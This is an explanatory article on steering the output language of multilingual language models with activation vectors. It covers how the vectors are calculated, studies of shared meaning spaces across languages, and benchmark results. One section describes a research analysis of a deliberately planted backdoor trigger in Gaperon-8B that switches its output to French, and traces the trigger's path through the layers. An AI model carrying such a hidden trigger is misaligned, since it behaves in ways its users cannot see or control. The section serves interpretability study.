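# Steering output language and concepts with cross-lingual activation vectors

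## What steering vectors are and how language vectors are calculated

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector, which is a list of numbers, to its internal state while it runs. It does not require retraining the model or changing the user's text. In a multilingual model, it can change the language of an answer. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing steering methods, gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. When the model was asked in Russian how to improve one's critical thinking, with the instruction "Respond in English" attached, it answered in Russian. It answered in English after the instruction was removed and a vector for English was added to its internal state.

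The added vector is called a steering vector. A language vector is a steering vector meant to change the language of the output, while a concept vector is meant to change the topic, style, sentiment or some other trait, whatever the language. Researchers who study multilingual models ask whether a language vector changes anything besides the language, and whether a concept vector made from English text still works when the user writes in, say, Hindi. Nearly all of this research uses open models, because steering requires access to a model's internal numbers.

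### The steering rule

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. In GPT-2-XL, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, each vector has 1,600 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer moves information between tokens, computes an update for each vector and adds the update to that vector. The running total for each token is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

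Because every layer works by adding to the stream, a researcher can add something too. Write h for the residual stream at one layer and one token, v for the steering vector, and α for a number that sets the steering strength. The rule is

h ← h + αv

and the remaining layers then process the changed h in the usual way. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) gives the rule in this form and pairs it with a useful control, random vectors of the same length as v. If a random push of equal size changed the output just as much, the particular direction of v would explain nothing.

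### Where the technique came from

The idea behind steering vectors goes back to arithmetic on word vectors. In 2013 language models, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", so subtracting "man" from "woman" and adding the result to "king" gave a vector close to "queen". The pattern was less general than it looked. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on an early test but under 30% on a larger one, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026).

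Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020) applied the same arithmetic to languages in *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT*. Multilingual BERT is a Google model trained to fill in missing words in Wikipedia text in 104 languages. Liu and colleagues averaged its internal vectors over English text and over text in another language, then subtracted the English average from the other. They multiplied the result by α and added it to every token of an English sentence at one layer. The model then produced tokens in the other language, most of them translations of individual English words. More tokens switched language as α rose from zero, while the output stayed English when α was negative. Liu and colleagues judged the quality of the translations unacceptable. They reported the share of tokens that had switched language and BLEU-1, which measures how many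 single words of the output also occur in a reference translation.

Two papers from later in 2020 used similar methods. *It's not Greek to mBERT* subtracted a vector for the source language from a word's representation, added one for the target language and looked up the nearest words in the vocabulary. *Looking for Clues of Language in Multilingual BERT to Improve Cross-lingual Generalization* used the same shift, and also tried only subtracting each language's average, to bring all languages into a common space. Language vectors are therefore about three years older than the work that made steering popular in chat models.

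That work began with Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Earlier researchers had found each steering vector by a separate numerical search. Turner and colleagues ran the model on two short prompts, "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. When they added the resulting vector to the model's activations, a method called activation addition, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. In GPT-2-XL, adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

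However, a vector made from a single pair of prompts is noisy, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair repeated one multiple-choice question, once with the answer letter that showed a behaviour and once with the letter for its opposite. The question is the same in both prompts, so it cancels in the subtraction, and the average keeps what separates the two answers. A vector made by subtracting one average activation from another is called a difference in means, or DiffMean, and most language vectors are of this type.

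Panickssery and colleagues also found that steering can be uneven. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the answer that accepted correction by humans was 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83 with α at −1, 0 and +1. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, the figures were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the vector slightly lowered sycophancy when it was meant to raise it. Large values of α made the text of open-ended answers worse, so the team kept to a limited range.

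The usual explanation for why adding a vector works is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents features of its input as directions in activation space. If "French" is a direction, then moving along it should make the output more French. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has counterexamples, such as models that represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because evidence about one feature in one model settles little about other features or models.

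The hypothesis has some direct support for languages. Lee and colleagues cite work that found an English-to-French direction in Llama 2 7B, but the theory behind that work covers only the last layer, and steering usually acts on earlier ones. A large share of the papers that invoke the hypothesis assume it to justify linear tools such as steering vectors. The hypothesis makes a language vector plausible, but only an experiment can show whether a given vector works in a given model and layer.

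### From averages to a language vector

Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, describe the calculation in a form that covers most of the variants. They use FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in 200 languages. For each language, they run the sentences through the model and, at every layer, average the residual stream over the tokens of each sentence and then over the sentences. They leave out the first token, which marks the start of the text, because they assume it carries less information about the language. Below, m(German) denotes the resulting mean for German, and likewise for other languages.

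These means still contain whatever all the languages have in common. Sterz and colleagues therefore average the means over all languages, which gives a shared mean c, and subtract it from each one. This is centring:

r(German) = m(German) − c

What comes next depends on the prompt. If the user writes in German and should get German, r(German) is the steering vector on its own. If the user writes in English and wants German, the vector is r(German) − r(English), which pushes the state towards German and at the same time away from English. In either case Sterz and colleagues divide the vector by its length, so that the new length is 1, and then multiply by α. With double bars for length, the full rule for a change of language is

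h ← h + α · (r(target) − r(prompt)) / ‖r(target) − r(prompt)‖

Sterz and colleagues suspected that states of an unusual length might make the model's output collapse, so they included an optional step that rescales the new h to the length of the old one.

### A worked example

In this invented example, each token is represented by two numbers, and three languages have the means below. The average of these means, called the shared mean, is (2, 3).

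| Language | Mean activation | Centred vector |
|---|---|---|
| English | (4, 1) | (2, −2) |
| German | (1, 5) | (−1, 2) |
| French | (1, 3) | (−1, 0) |

The vector for getting a German answer to an English prompt is the German vector minus the English one, or (−1, 2) − (2, −2) = (−3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so dividing by the length gives (−0.6, 0.8). Multiplying by an α of 5 gives (−3, 4) again, and adding that to a token's state of (5, 2) moves it to (2, 6).

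The move also lengthens the state from √29, about 5.39, to √40, about 6.32. Multiplying (2, 6) by 5.39/6.32, or roughly 0.85, gives (1.70, 5.11), which has the old length and still points in the new direction.

The two means are 5 apart, so an α of 5 would move a token at the English mean exactly to the German mean. A token already at the German mean, (1, 5), would move by the same amount to (−2, 9), which is far from all three languages. Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, observe that in nearly all published methods of language steering, the added vector does not depend on the current state. They worry that adding it can put the state in the right place for the language but degrade it in other dimensions. The method they adapt trains a small classifier for each layer and adds the smallest vector that brings the state into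 the target language's region, which is zero if the state is already there.

Values of α from different studies are hard to compare. When the vector has length 1, α is the size of the step. Turner and colleagues and Liu and colleagues instead multiply the raw difference by α, so the step also depends on the distance between the two averages. The best α also varies by layer. *CLaS-Bench* reports that, with normalised vectors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an α of 1 was enough at early layers, while an α of 5 worked best around layer 20. It also reports that strong steering at an early layer badly damaged the coherence of the text.

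Researchers also add the vector at different tokens. Sterz and colleagues add it at every input token except the first, while Panickssery and colleagues add it at every token after the user's prompt. The interventions in two studies may therefore be quite different even if the reported α is the same.

### When centring matters

In the step from English to German, the shared mean played no part. Subtracting the uncentred means gives (1, 5) − (4, 1) = (−3, 4), the same vector as before. This is true in general, because c appears once with each sign:

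(m(target) − c) − (m(prompt) − c) = m(target) − m(prompt)

*CLaS-Bench* subtracts one language's mean activation directly from the other's, which is the same formula Sterz and colleagues use to change languages. Any difference between their vectors must therefore come from the texts and the details of averaging.

Centring matters when the target's vector is used alone. Suppose again that α = 5 and the state is (5, 2). The centred German vector (−1, 2), scaled to length 5, is (−2.24, 4.47) and moves the state to (2.76, 6.47). The uncentred mean (1, 5), scaled in the same way, is (0.98, 4.90) and moves it to (5.98, 6.90). The uncentred vector raises the first coordinate even though German lies below English on it, because much of an uncentred mean is common to all languages. The uncentred German and French means have a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means they point in the same direction.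 After centring, the similarity is 0.45.

Real models have such a common offset. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, then found the tokens most closely associated with each average. The top five were the same for all three genres, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". After they centred the averages by subtracting the average activation over general training text, the tokens included "enchanted" and "magical" for fantasy and "victorious" for sports. They also tested vectors that make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital or translating an English word into French. Centring raised accuracy across six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15 of GPT-J-6B, though it did not help at every layer. Jorgensen and colleagues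 guessed that methods which subtract an opposite, such as love minus hate, may centre implicitly. The algebra above supports this, at least when both sides have the same offset.

Some methods look different but give nearly the same vector. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) takes the mean for one of eleven languages, subtracts the mean of all the others and normalises the result. In the invented example, German minus the average of English and French is (1, 5) − (2.5, 2) = (−1.5, 3), which is 1.5 times the centred vector (−1, 2). With n languages of equal weight, the factor is always n/(n − 1), and normalising removes it. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) subtracts within each pair of matching samples and then averages the differences. With equal numbers of samples, this is the same as subtracting the averages. In that paper, averaging over all tokens of a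 sample worked consistently better than using the last token alone.

### Why translations make better raw material

An average over texts captures everything those texts have in common, including any shared topic as well as the language. If the English sample consisted of football reports and the German sample of recipes, the difference between the means would reflect both the change from football to cooking and the change from English to German. If recipes shifted the invented German mean by (2, 0), the vector from English to German would be (−1, 4) instead of (−3, 4), and a model steered with it might write about food in German.

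Parallel text, meaning the same sentences in several languages, removes this problem. The topics are identical in both languages, so they cancel, just as the shared question cancels in the pairs of Panickssery and colleagues. Sterz and colleagues base their method on the idea that when two texts are translations of each other, the differences in activations should come mainly from how the model encodes the language. The topics cancel completely only if the model represents them the same way in both languages, which is an empirical question.

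Other studies rely on less controlled material. *Looking for Clues of Language in Multilingual BERT to Improve Cross-lingual Generalization* assumed that the mean over a language's corpus carries information about the language and none about meaning, an assumption the paper concedes seems naive. *CLaS-Bench* computed its means from CulturaX, a large collection of web text, with ten million tokens per language. Averaging over that much text removes chance differences in topic, but not lasting differences in what people write about. If German pages discuss German politics more than English pages do, the vector will retain some of that difference in topic. This may be harmless for someone who only wants German output, but it weakens any claim that the vector contains only language.

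Parallel text cannot separate a language from its script, because a Japanese translation is written in Japanese characters. Sterz and colleagues found that languages in the Latin script tended to have similar vectors, and that Llama 3.1 had similar vectors for Chinese and Japanese, which belong to different families but share many characters. They also used every available sentence in FLORES-200, so the minimum number needed is unknown.

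### Concept vectors and the three languages to keep apart

A concept vector is calculated by the same subtraction with a different contrast. In love minus hate, the two prompts differ in sentiment but are both in English, so English should cancel, much as the topic cancels between translations. But if a researcher takes the average activation over English love letters and subtracts the average over general text in many languages, the result will contain some English along with the affection, and this may make the steered model drift into English.

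Experiments with concept vectors can involve three languages. The extraction language is the language of the texts used to calculate the vector, the prompt language is the one the user writes in, and the target language is the one the answer should be in. If a team calculates a love-minus-hate vector from English prompts and a user asks in Hindi for a reply in French, the extraction language is English, the prompt language is Hindi and the target language is French. Many tests use the same language for prompt and target, and check only whether a vector extracted from a different language still works. A language vector has no single extraction language, because calculating it requires texts in at least two languages.

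### Language confusion and how to measure it

The Russian answer to a request for English is an example of language confusion, in which a model answers in the wrong language or changes language partway through an answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko et al., 2024) introduced the term and the Language Confusion Benchmark, which measures the problem in 15 languages. The wrong language may appear in the whole response, in some lines, or in a single word of an otherwise correct sentence. The term covers only errors, so it excludes the deliberate language mixing of bilingual speakers.

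Their benchmark has a monolingual part, in which the user writes in a language and expects the answer in it, and a cross-lingual part, in which an English prompt asks for an answer in another language. The main measure is the line-level pass rate, or LPR. A program splits each response into lines, and fastText, an automatic language classifier, labels every line of more than four words. In the original definition, a response passes if all its lines are in the right language:

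LPR = responses without a wrong line / all responses

Llama 3 70B Instruct had an LPR of 46.0% on the monolingual part and 30.3% on the cross-lingual part. Its successor, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, reached 99.0% and 81.4%, so it nearly solved the easier monolingual part but still made many errors on the cross-lingual part.

Steering studies do not all define LPR the same way. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the original definition and reports the share of correct lines separately, as line-level accuracy. Sterz and colleagues describe LPR as the percentage of lines in the expected language. They cite GPT-4o's 88% on Portuguese in the cross-lingual part as a percentage of lines, although Marchisio and colleagues were counting responses. The two definitions can give very different scores. Ten answers of ten lines,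 each with one stray English line, score 0% by the original definition and 90% as a share of lines. When answers are equally long, the share of correct lines is never lower than the original LPR.

Under either definition, LPR measures only the language of the output, so one German sentence repeated many times passes, as does a fluent German answer to a different question. Michaelov and colleagues therefore count a steered text as a success only if it meets two further conditions. It must be closer in meaning to a correct reference ending than to an incorrect one, and it must be about as predictable as normal text in the target language. They use a simple model of word sequences for the second check, because neural language models are prone to repetition and would score repetitive text too favorably.

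## Whether models store language and meaning separately

The shared content of two translations cancels in a language vector if the residual stream at some layer is a sum:

h = meaning part + language part

If a model stores language and meaning separately, subtracting the English part and adding the German part turns "book + English" into "book + German" without changing the concept. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) describes a strict version in which the two parts lie in orthogonal subspaces, so changing one has no effect on the other. If meaning and language are entangled instead, changing the language also changes the concept, and a language vector may damage the content of an answer.

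### Three hypotheses

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, distinguish three accounts of how a model might handle several languages. Under the neutral-space hypothesis, the English word "cat" and the Dutch word "kat" lead to the same internal state in the middle of the model, one that belongs to no language. Under the English-centred hypothesis, the languages also share a space, but it is the space of the language that dominates the training data, which for most models is English. The state for "kat" would then look much like the state for "cat". Under the separate-spaces hypothesis, the model processes each language in its own space.

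If a model represented each language in a separate space, with no shared component for meaning, the difference between Dutch and English would vary from word to word, and no single steering vector could convert every word. In early experiments on Multilingual BERT, Liu and colleagues turned many English words into their translations with one vector, which is evidence against an extreme form of this hypothesis.

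Language vectors could work whether the common space is language-neutral or English-centred. But a concept vector extracted from Dutch text should work as well as one from English only if the space is neutral. Different hypotheses may also hold for different layers or kinds of words.

### The logit lens

Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, a technique that the writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. To compute next-token probabilities, a model multiplies its final state by the unembedding matrix, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary and so gives each token a score. States at earlier layers have the same number of entries, so researchers can apply the same conversion to them and see which token the model would predict if it stopped there.

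Suppose each state has only two numbers, and the unembedding vector is (2, 1) for the English "water" and (1, 2) for the French "eau". A middle-layer state of (3, 1) gives "water" a score of 2·3 + 1·1 = 7 and "eau" a score of 1·3 + 2·1 = 5, so the lens shows "water". If later layers move the state to (2, 3), "water" scores 7 and "eau" scores 8, so the model writes "eau".

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) reported that when Llama 2's prompt and answer were in other languages, its middle layers still decoded to a fitting English word before the word in the target language appeared. To explain this, the paper proposes a common concept space that lies closer to English words than to words in other languages. It does not conclude that the model translates the prompt into English and works from there.

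The language that appears in a model's middle layers depends on its training data. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compared models trained mostly on English, English-dominated models with further training in a second language, and models trained from scratch on other data mixtures. Two models with substantial Japanese training, Swallow and LLM-jp, were centred on Japanese, according to Schut and colleagues' summary of the results. "English-centred" is therefore shorthand for favouring whichever language dominates training.

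### How often English words appear on the way

These early studies mostly used tasks with one-word answers. Schut and colleagues instead let four open models write freely in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, with English as the baseline. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake. The lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" in English before the French nouns appeared, but it showed no English equivalents for the grammatical words "du" and "le". In a Dutch example, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch verb "kweken", which may mean that the model prepares some words in advance.

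Schut and colleagues had each model generate 720 sentences and collected the English words that the lens found for each generated word. GPT-4o then picked the English word closest in meaning to the generated word and graded the match from 1 to 5. A word counted as routed through English if the grade was 4 (a close synonym) or 5 (an exact translation). The table gives the percentage of generated words routed through English and the number of languages that the team counts in each model's training.

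| Model | Training languages | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 72 | 67 | 72 | 71 | 70 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69 | 63 | 71 | 69 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 51 | 57 | 58 | 55 | 55 |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 58 | 49 | 50 | 41 | 50 |

Nouns and verbs accounted for most of the routing. In Llama and Aya, prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom passed through English.

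The exact percentages may be too high because the test was generous. For example, one of the worked examples that Schut and colleagues gave GPT-4o treats "how" as a close synonym of the Dutch "waarop", which means "on which". The team checked 100 of the gradings by hand. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in English and Dutch, are also a problem because nobody can tell which language the lens output is in. But shared spellings can't explain the whole effect, since between 41% and 71% of Mandarin words also met the test, and Mandarin shares no spellings with English.

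The way a model splits words into tokens could also favour English. Mixtral has no single token for any of the 64 Mandarin words in the team's list, so the lens could not show any of them whole. But Gemma has single tokens for 50 of the 64, and its figure for Mandarin is about the same as Mixtral's (71% against 69%). A shortage of whole Mandarin tokens is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

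On average, models trained on more languages routed fewer words through English. Schut and colleagues offer the number of training languages as one explanation for the differences between models and model size as another, with smaller models relying more on English. Neither explanation fits all the results. Aya had Dutch in its training data and Llama did not, yet Aya routed more Dutch words through English than Llama did. Aya also has half as many parameters as Llama, yet on average it routed the fewest words through English of the four models.

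The smaller Aya-23-8B may not rely on a single intermediate language. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, found that it activated representations of related languages while translating, whereas English-centred models used a single pivot language. This does not contradict the results of Schut and colleagues, who studied a different model and task. Both sets of results suggest that the training mixture influences which intermediate languages a model uses.

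The results for function words are harder to interpret. Schut and colleagues take the lack of English routing as evidence that the model processes these words in the output language. But many function words have no exact English counterpart, so a shared grammatical representation might not decode to any particular English word. Schut and colleagues themselves cite Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), who found that two smaller models share representations of grammatical concepts across languages.

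### Mixing the same fact in two languages

A second experiment by Schut and colleagues tested the sum more directly. They took prompts that ask for a country's capital and translated them. If the sum is right, the state for "the capital of Canada is" consists of an Ottawa part and an English part, and the state for the Dutch version consists of the same Ottawa part and a Dutch part. A mixture with weight w on the Dutch state is then

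w · h(Dutch prompt) + (1 − w) · h(English prompt) = Ottawa + w · Dutch + (1 − w) · English

The Ottawa part keeps its full strength at every w, because the weights add up to 1. Only the language should change as w goes from 0 to 1.

The team fed such mixtures into the remaining layers and counted an answer as correct if it named the right city in either language. Accuracy was generally between the model's accuracies in the two languages, with no sign that mixing destroyed the fact. The language of the answer changed with w, but not evenly, and all four models were biased towards English. Gemma, for example, was most likely to answer in English, then German, French and Dutch.

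A common space tilted towards English would produce this result, but the result is fairly weak evidence against separate spaces. Suppose the model stored "Ottawa in Dutch" and "Ottawa in English" as unrelated vectors. The mixture would contain a weakened copy of each, and the later layers might use the stronger one and still name the right city. If storage were separate, accuracy should drop somewhat near an even mixture, where both copies are weak, so the lack of a clear dip is some evidence against it. A sharper test would need an intervention for which the two accounts predict different answers.

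### Moving a concept between prompts

Dumas and colleagues designed such a test with activation patching, copying an activation from one run of a model into another to see its effect. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, numbered here from 0 to 31. Each prompt contains five example translations of single words, followed by a new word to translate.

In the first experiment, the source prompt asks the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian. The target prompt asks it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researchers run the source prompt and save the residual stream at its last token after one layer. They then run the target prompt, replace the residual stream at its last token after the same layer with the saved one, and let the run continue. They repeat this for every layer, using 200 pairs of prompts.

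Four answers are possible, since the concept may be book or lemon and the language may be Italian or Chinese. For each, Dumas and colleagues add up the probabilities of the first tokens of all suitable words, using a multilingual dictionary so that synonyms count. The most likely answer depends on where they patch:

| Patched layer | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
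| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Patching an early layer changes nothing, because the last token contains nothing specific to the task yet. From layer 12, it contains the output language, so the copied state switches the answer to Italian. The concept is still lemon because later layers take it from the French word earlier in the target prompt. From about layer 17, the last token also contains the concept, so the answer takes both its language and its concept from the source prompt. The model therefore determines the output language before the concept. This order may be specific to translation, since Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues (2025) found the reverse when models recalled facts.

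To get the missing answer, "book" in Chinese, the team overwrote the state at the last token of the word to be translated, instead of the last token of the prompt, at one layer and all later ones. The prompt still specified Chinese, and the model gave the Chinese word for "book" with high probability as long as patching began no later than layer 15. After that layer, the model had already copied the concept from the French word to the end of the prompt.

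So the researchers could change either the language or the concept without changing the other. This is encouraging for steering, but it does not yet prove that the model stores the concept apart from its language. The copied state might contain "the German word for book", and the model might have a routine that turns German words into Chinese ones. It would then need a separate routine from each language to each other language, or 90 routines for ten languages. It would need only ten if it converted a common concept into each output language.

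### Averaging a concept over languages

To decide between these possibilities, Dumas and colleagues collected states for the same concept from five source prompts with different input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and different output languages. They averaged the states and patched the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. If each state is a concept part plus a language part, the average is

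book + average of the five language parts

and the concept survives intact. If each state is an inseparable "book in German" or "book in Russian", the average is a blend of five different things, and a routine for any one pair of languages should struggle with it.

The average gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than a state from a single prompt did, and the same improvement appeared in other models, including Llama 2 70B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B. To test whether averaging helped simply by removing noise, the team also averaged over different example prompts while keeping the input and output languages fixed. This brought no gain, so the improvement must have come from combining languages.

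In the translation test, Chinese was both the output language and one of the five input languages, so the average contained a trace of the Chinese word, which weakens the test. Dumas and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment, where they patched averaged concepts into a prompt that asks for a dictionary definition and had the model write one. For English and French definitions, none of the source prompts contained words in the language of the definition. Measured by similarity to reference definitions, the results were comparable to or better than those from asking the model directly, and averages did slightly better than single states.

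These results are hard to explain if each language has its own meaning space. They do not settle whether the common space is neutral or English-centred, because averaging would work in either. If the states for the German, Dutch and Russian words for "book" all resemble the state for the English word, their average will resemble it too. The averaging experiment is therefore consistent with English words appearing under the logit lens, as long as English routing means that the common space is skewed towards English.

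*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* also supports the idea that languages share processing in the middle layers. A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of its layers into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. When models received the same text in different languages, the choice of experts depended on the language in early and late layers but was much more similar across languages in the middle layers. The models also performed better in languages whose tokens went to experts similar to those used for English. This is a correlation, and more training data in a language might explain both the better performance and the similarity to English.

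### Languages in other scripts

If languages share meaning in the middle layers, the model must later turn that meaning into the words of one language, in the right script. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) examined this step in languages that do not use the Latin alphabet. When Llama 2 7B translated the French word for "door" into Hindi, the logit lens showed pieces of "darwaza", the Hindi word in Latin letters, at layers 20 to 29. The Hindi characters appeared in later layers.

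Saji and colleagues then counted how often a piece of the romanised word had a probability above 0.1 in the last ten layers of Gemma 2 9B. They found such pieces in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese, perhaps because its characters do not spell out sounds or because the model was trained on so much Chinese. At any one layer, the pieces appeared in at most about 1% of cases for the first token of a word in most languages, and in up to about 20% for the last token. The team attributes this difference to the model still having to select the word at its start, whereas by the end only the spelling remains.

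They also repeated the patching experiment of Dumas and colleagues with Indian-language words written in their native script and in Latin letters. The concept transferred almost identically from both. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical, stayed below 0.01. In another test, the word emerged one or two layers earlier when the model had to answer in Latin letters than when it had to answer in the native script.

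Parallel text cannot separate a language from its script. In RomanLens, Saji and colleagues suggest that script has little effect on how the model stores a word's meaning but considerably more on the last steps before output. A language vector for Hindi may therefore contain both a Hindi part and a Devanagari part, and their relative weight could vary by layer. However, Saji and colleagues did not test steering vectors, and the logit lens is unreliable for scripts whose characters the tokenizer breaks into bytes. They also do not explain why some languages show more romanisation than others.

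### How a planted switch travels through the layers

The patching experiments take the output language from a prompt full of translation examples. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a cleaner switch, a trigger that the developers of Gaperon-8B planted in its training data. Gaperon-8B is an open model trained mainly on English and French. When three particular Latin words followed an English text, the model continued in French 98.9% of the time.

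Kulumba and colleagues compared a normal run of a triggered prompt with a run in which they had replaced the trigger with random noise. They then copied single activations from the first run into the second and measured how far the output moved back from English to French. The switch went through three stages:

- In layers 3 to 7, attention heads, which move information between tokens, collected the trigger at the last token. About ten heads shared the work, and none accounted for more than about 3% of the effect.
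- From layer 8 to layer 30, the last token carried the signal onwards. Replacing its state at any one layer with the corrupted version removed the switch almost completely, so no second route existed.
- In layer 31, the last one, the part of the layer that updates each token separately turned the signal into higher scores for French words. It accounted for about 62% of the effect.

The team trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell French from English text. In the middle stage, the classifiers labelled the triggered state as English from layer 17 to layer 26. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the signal runs at right angles to the model's ordinary French direction, which they calculated by averaging the differences between 30 pairs of French and English sentences. They caution that these differences did not agree well with one another at layers 16 to 29, so there was no stable French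 direction in those layers to compare the signal with.

The caveat matters for steering because the language vector is an average of French-minus-English differences. If each state were exactly the sum of a meaning part and a language part, the difference would be the same for every pair of translations. In the middle layers of Gaperon, it varied between pairs, at least at the positions measured. Thirty pairs in one model are too few to refute the assumption that the parts simply add, but they show that it can hold for the concepts in a translation test and fit poorly elsewhere.

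A simpler explanation is that the classifier may have learned to identify the language of the text so far, not the language of the next word, since training on ordinary text never required it to distinguish the two. A triggered prompt is English text that the model is about to continue in French, so "English" would then be the correct label. Dumas and colleagues likewise found the output language represented at the last token of a prompt, although the word to translate was in a different language. The "language part" of a state may therefore consist of both the language of the text so far and the language of the output. A vector calculated from ordinary monolingual text mixes them because they are always the same in such text.

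Kulumba and colleagues studied one trigger for switching to French, which had been deliberately planted in the training data, so the model may process ordinary requests for French differently. Their results for a second trigger, which switches to German, were too noisy to interpret because the model had been trained on little German.

### What decoding and patching can show

Schut and colleagues disagree with Dumas and colleagues about whether the common space is neutral, partly because they measured different things. The logit lens measures how closely a state resembles the vectors for output words. In the invented example, a state of (2.5, 2.5) gives "water" and "eau" the same score. Shifting it slightly to (2.6, 2.4) gives scores of 7.6 and 7.4, so the top word is now "water", just as it was for (3, 1). Counting top words therefore treats a slight tilt towards English like a strong one.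 It also can't show whether later layers use the English component. If removing that component left the French sentence unchanged, the English word would have been a by-product.

Patching shows that a state causes an answer, but most of the evidence concerns single common nouns. Dumas and colleagues note that they tested only simple concepts and none specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Tasks with only one correct word also leave little room for a preference for English to appear. Schut and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation for the disagreement. Another they suggest is that a model contains a language-neutral version of a concept but does not always use it when generating text. They also have some causal evidence of their own, since topic vectors extracted from English worked better than those from the output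 language.

For language vectors, the disagreement matters less than it might seem, because one vector can still change the language of many words in a common space that tilts towards English. The difference between translating words and steering a whole answer matters more. A steered answer can run to hundreds of tokens and needs correct articles, word order and verb endings as well as nouns. The word-translation experiments did not test whether all of these stay correct when the language changes.

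## Tests that force answers into another language

*CLaS-Bench*, which appeared in January 2026, tests language steering on whole answers. It contains 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages, on subjects from quantum computing to business emails. Google Translate translated the questions from English, and native speakers corrected the translations. The benchmark pairs every prompt language with every target language, so each target has 70 × 32 = 2,240 prompts. The paper tests two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, the second of which was designed for multilingual use.

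### How the benchmark scores an answer

*CLaS-Bench* measures two things. F is the share of answers that fastText assigns to the target language. R is the relevance of the answers, which another language model, Qwen-3-8B, rates as 0 (unrelated or gibberish), 1 (partly relevant) or 2 (relevant and coherent). The judge has instructions to ignore the language of the answer. R is the average rating divided by 2, so it also runs from 0 to 1. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

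S = 2FR / (F + R)

The harmonic mean stays low if either part is low. When Llama received questions with the added instruction "Respond in English", only 3.7% of its answers were in English, but their relevance was 92.6%. The score is therefore

2 × 3.7 × 92.6 / (3.7 + 92.6) = 7.1

whereas an ordinary average would be about 48. Even the 3.7% is flattering. One prompt in 32 is already in English, so a model that ignored the instruction and always answered in the prompt language would reach 3.1%. For the same reason, a steering vector with no effect at all still scores about 6.

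The score combines two averages, so it doesn't show whether the same answers did well on both. Suppose the target is German, and half the answers are German gibberish while the other half are sensible Russian. F and R are then both about 50%, and so is the score, although no answer is usable. Michaelov and colleagues avoid this with a stricter test that requires each text to meet all its conditions at once.

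### Vectors against written instructions

*CLaS-Bench* compared difference in means with five other steering methods and two kinds of written instruction, one in English ("Respond in German") and one in the target language ("Antworte auf Deutsch"). Among the steering methods, the language-neuron method changes individual neurons that are active mainly in one language. Another method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, and takes the difference in means over those features.

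| Method | Llama: in target language | Llama: relevance | Llama: score | Aya: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 83.1 |
| Language neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 84.2 |
| Instruction in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 | 90.2 |
| Instruction in target language | 53.5 | 90.4 | 67.3 | 88.9 |
| Probe direction | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 | 15.0 |
| SAE difference | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 | not tested |
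| Discriminant analysis | 13.9 | 79.3 | 23.6 | 11.1 |
| Principal components | 48.6 | 8.9 | 15.1 | 7.1 |

On Llama, difference in means beat both instructions by about 17 points. On Aya, both instructions beat every steering method. Difference in means did better than the English instruction for only two targets, English and Tibetan.

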